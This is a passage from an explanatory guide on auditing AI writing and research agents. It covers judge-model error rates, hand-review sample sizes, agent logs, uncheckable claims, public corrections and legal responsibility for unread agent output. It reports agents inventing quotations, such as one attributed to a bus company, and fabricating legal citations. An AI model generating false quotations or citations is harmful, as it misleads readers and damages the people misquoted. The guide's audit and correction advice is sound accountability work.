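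The estimate is sensitive to the two rates. It falls to about 8% if the judge wrongly flags 15% of sound claims instead of 10%, and rises to 20% if the judge wrongly flags 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by the gap between the two rates. For GPT-4o on Verma's wrong pages, that gap was 0.26 under the original instructions, so any error in the numerator would grow almost fourfold.

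Editors also need to check many claims by hand to measure a judge's catch rate precisely. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but even 100 can leave a wide margin of error. If 14 of 100 reviewed claims contain real errors and the judge caught 11, its catch rate is 79%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 92%. The reviewed claims have to include some that the judge passed, because any errors it missed will be among those.

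### What the audit needs from the agent

An auditor who has only the finished report can't tell whether the agent misread a page, read an earlier version or never opened it. To find out, the auditor needs the agent's stored snippets and archived pages, plus a log of searches, page visits and hand-offs between components. The log should include what each component received as well as what it wrote. Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate software for each of their three systems to extract this information. A buyer could save a good deal of work by asking for a documented log format before choosing an agent.

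Auditors cannot check some claims. The source may be behind a paywall, or the site may block automated visitors. A fifth of the court opinions that Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. If an interview was not recorded, the auditor has nothing to compare with the quotation. An editor can find the quoted person's contact details independently and ask them to confirm the quotation, but they may not remember their exact words, or may regret them.

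Auditors should count uncheckable claims separately. If 8 of 100 claims are unsupported and another 12 are uncheckable, between 8% and 20% of the sample is unsupported. Treating the 12 as sound would overstate the accuracy of an agent that cites obscure sources, and treating them as false would penalize honest work. Liu and colleagues saw a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, make the second mistake. It flagged as fabricated 66% of 132 genuine citations that were missing from a free legal database. GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere, flagged 25%.

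### Correcting the record

When an audit finds a false quotation in published work, the editor should first tell the person misquoted. They have the most at stake and may know whether they said something similar elsewhere. The editor should tell them the false words, where they appeared and what the publisher intends to do, without waiting for the publisher to work out how the error happened.

The public correction should give the false statement and the true one, and explain how the error arose. For the invented bus company, it might read:

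"An earlier version of this report quoted Marlow Vale Buses as saying that new tyres 'cut fuel use by 6% across our fleet'. The company did not say this. An AI agent generated the words, and we did not check them against the press release, which reports a cut of 'up to 6%' in a trial on 12 buses."

If a correction note reads only "a quotation has been updated", people who read the first version can't tell what to stop believing. The note should repeat the false words and state immediately afterward that they are wrong, because a search tool may pick up the quotation and leave out a correction further down the page.

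A publisher can correct a text without retracting it if the text still holds without the false part, as The New York Times did when it replaced one invented remark attributed to Pierre Poilievre. If the main argument depends on the false material, or there are so many errors that nobody can vouch for the rest, the publisher should retract the whole text, leave a notice at the original address, and contact anyone who republished it. If the publisher silently deletes or rewrites the text, copies stay in circulation with no notice of the error.

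Then the editor should search earlier work for the same fault. Peter Vandermeersch found two bad articles and stopped there, and people found more errors in Steven Rosenbaum's book as they looked further. An agent's log makes this search easier because it shows which reports used the same model, instructions and search tool. The editor can rerun the verbatim check on all of them and hand-check a sample of their paraphrases. The editor should also correct the agent's saved notes, or the agent may use the same false sentence again.

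### Who answers when nobody read it

Courts have held the person who files a legal document responsible for its errors. One lawyer, who had Claude repair a draft and filed it without reading it, paid the fine himself. According to Liu and colleagues, judges are imposing harsher penalties because, as one court put it, "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The argument for this rule is that the person filing chose to use the tool and had the last chance to check.

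Liu and colleagues think penalties alone are a poor answer. They come after the harm, courts apply them unevenly, and they fall hard on people without lawyers, who often can't afford the databases needed to check a citation. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably say that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free national database, but the United States has no equivalent. On this view, governments that expect people to check citations should give them the means.

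The opposing side might also share the duty to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court penalised a lawyer for fabricated citations but declined to award the opponents any money, partly because they had not alerted the court. Verma suggests that lawyers may come to have a duty to check their opponents' citations too. Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider opponents and judges badly placed to do this checking. Readers of a published report are in an even worse position, because they have neither the agent's log nor an opposing lawyer's incentive to find errors.

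In a libel case such as *Masson*, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If nobody read an agent's text before it was published, nobody knew what it said, so the person misquoted would have to argue that publishing it unread was reckless. If that argument failed, the law would create a bad incentive by making it safer for publishers not to read what their agents write.

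The developer may also be at fault, particularly if the product labels generated words as quotations. Julia Angwin is suing the company behind Grammarly, though over the use of people's names rather than false statements about them. But the person misquoted usually can't tell which model or search service caused the error. The organisation that published the text can find out and then raise the error with the developer.

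The publisher should be accountable to the person misquoted and to readers, whether or not anyone on its staff read the text. Before the agent starts, the publisher should name an editor who has the time to carry out the audit and the authority to stop publication, because an editor who lacks either would be blamed for errors they couldn't prevent.
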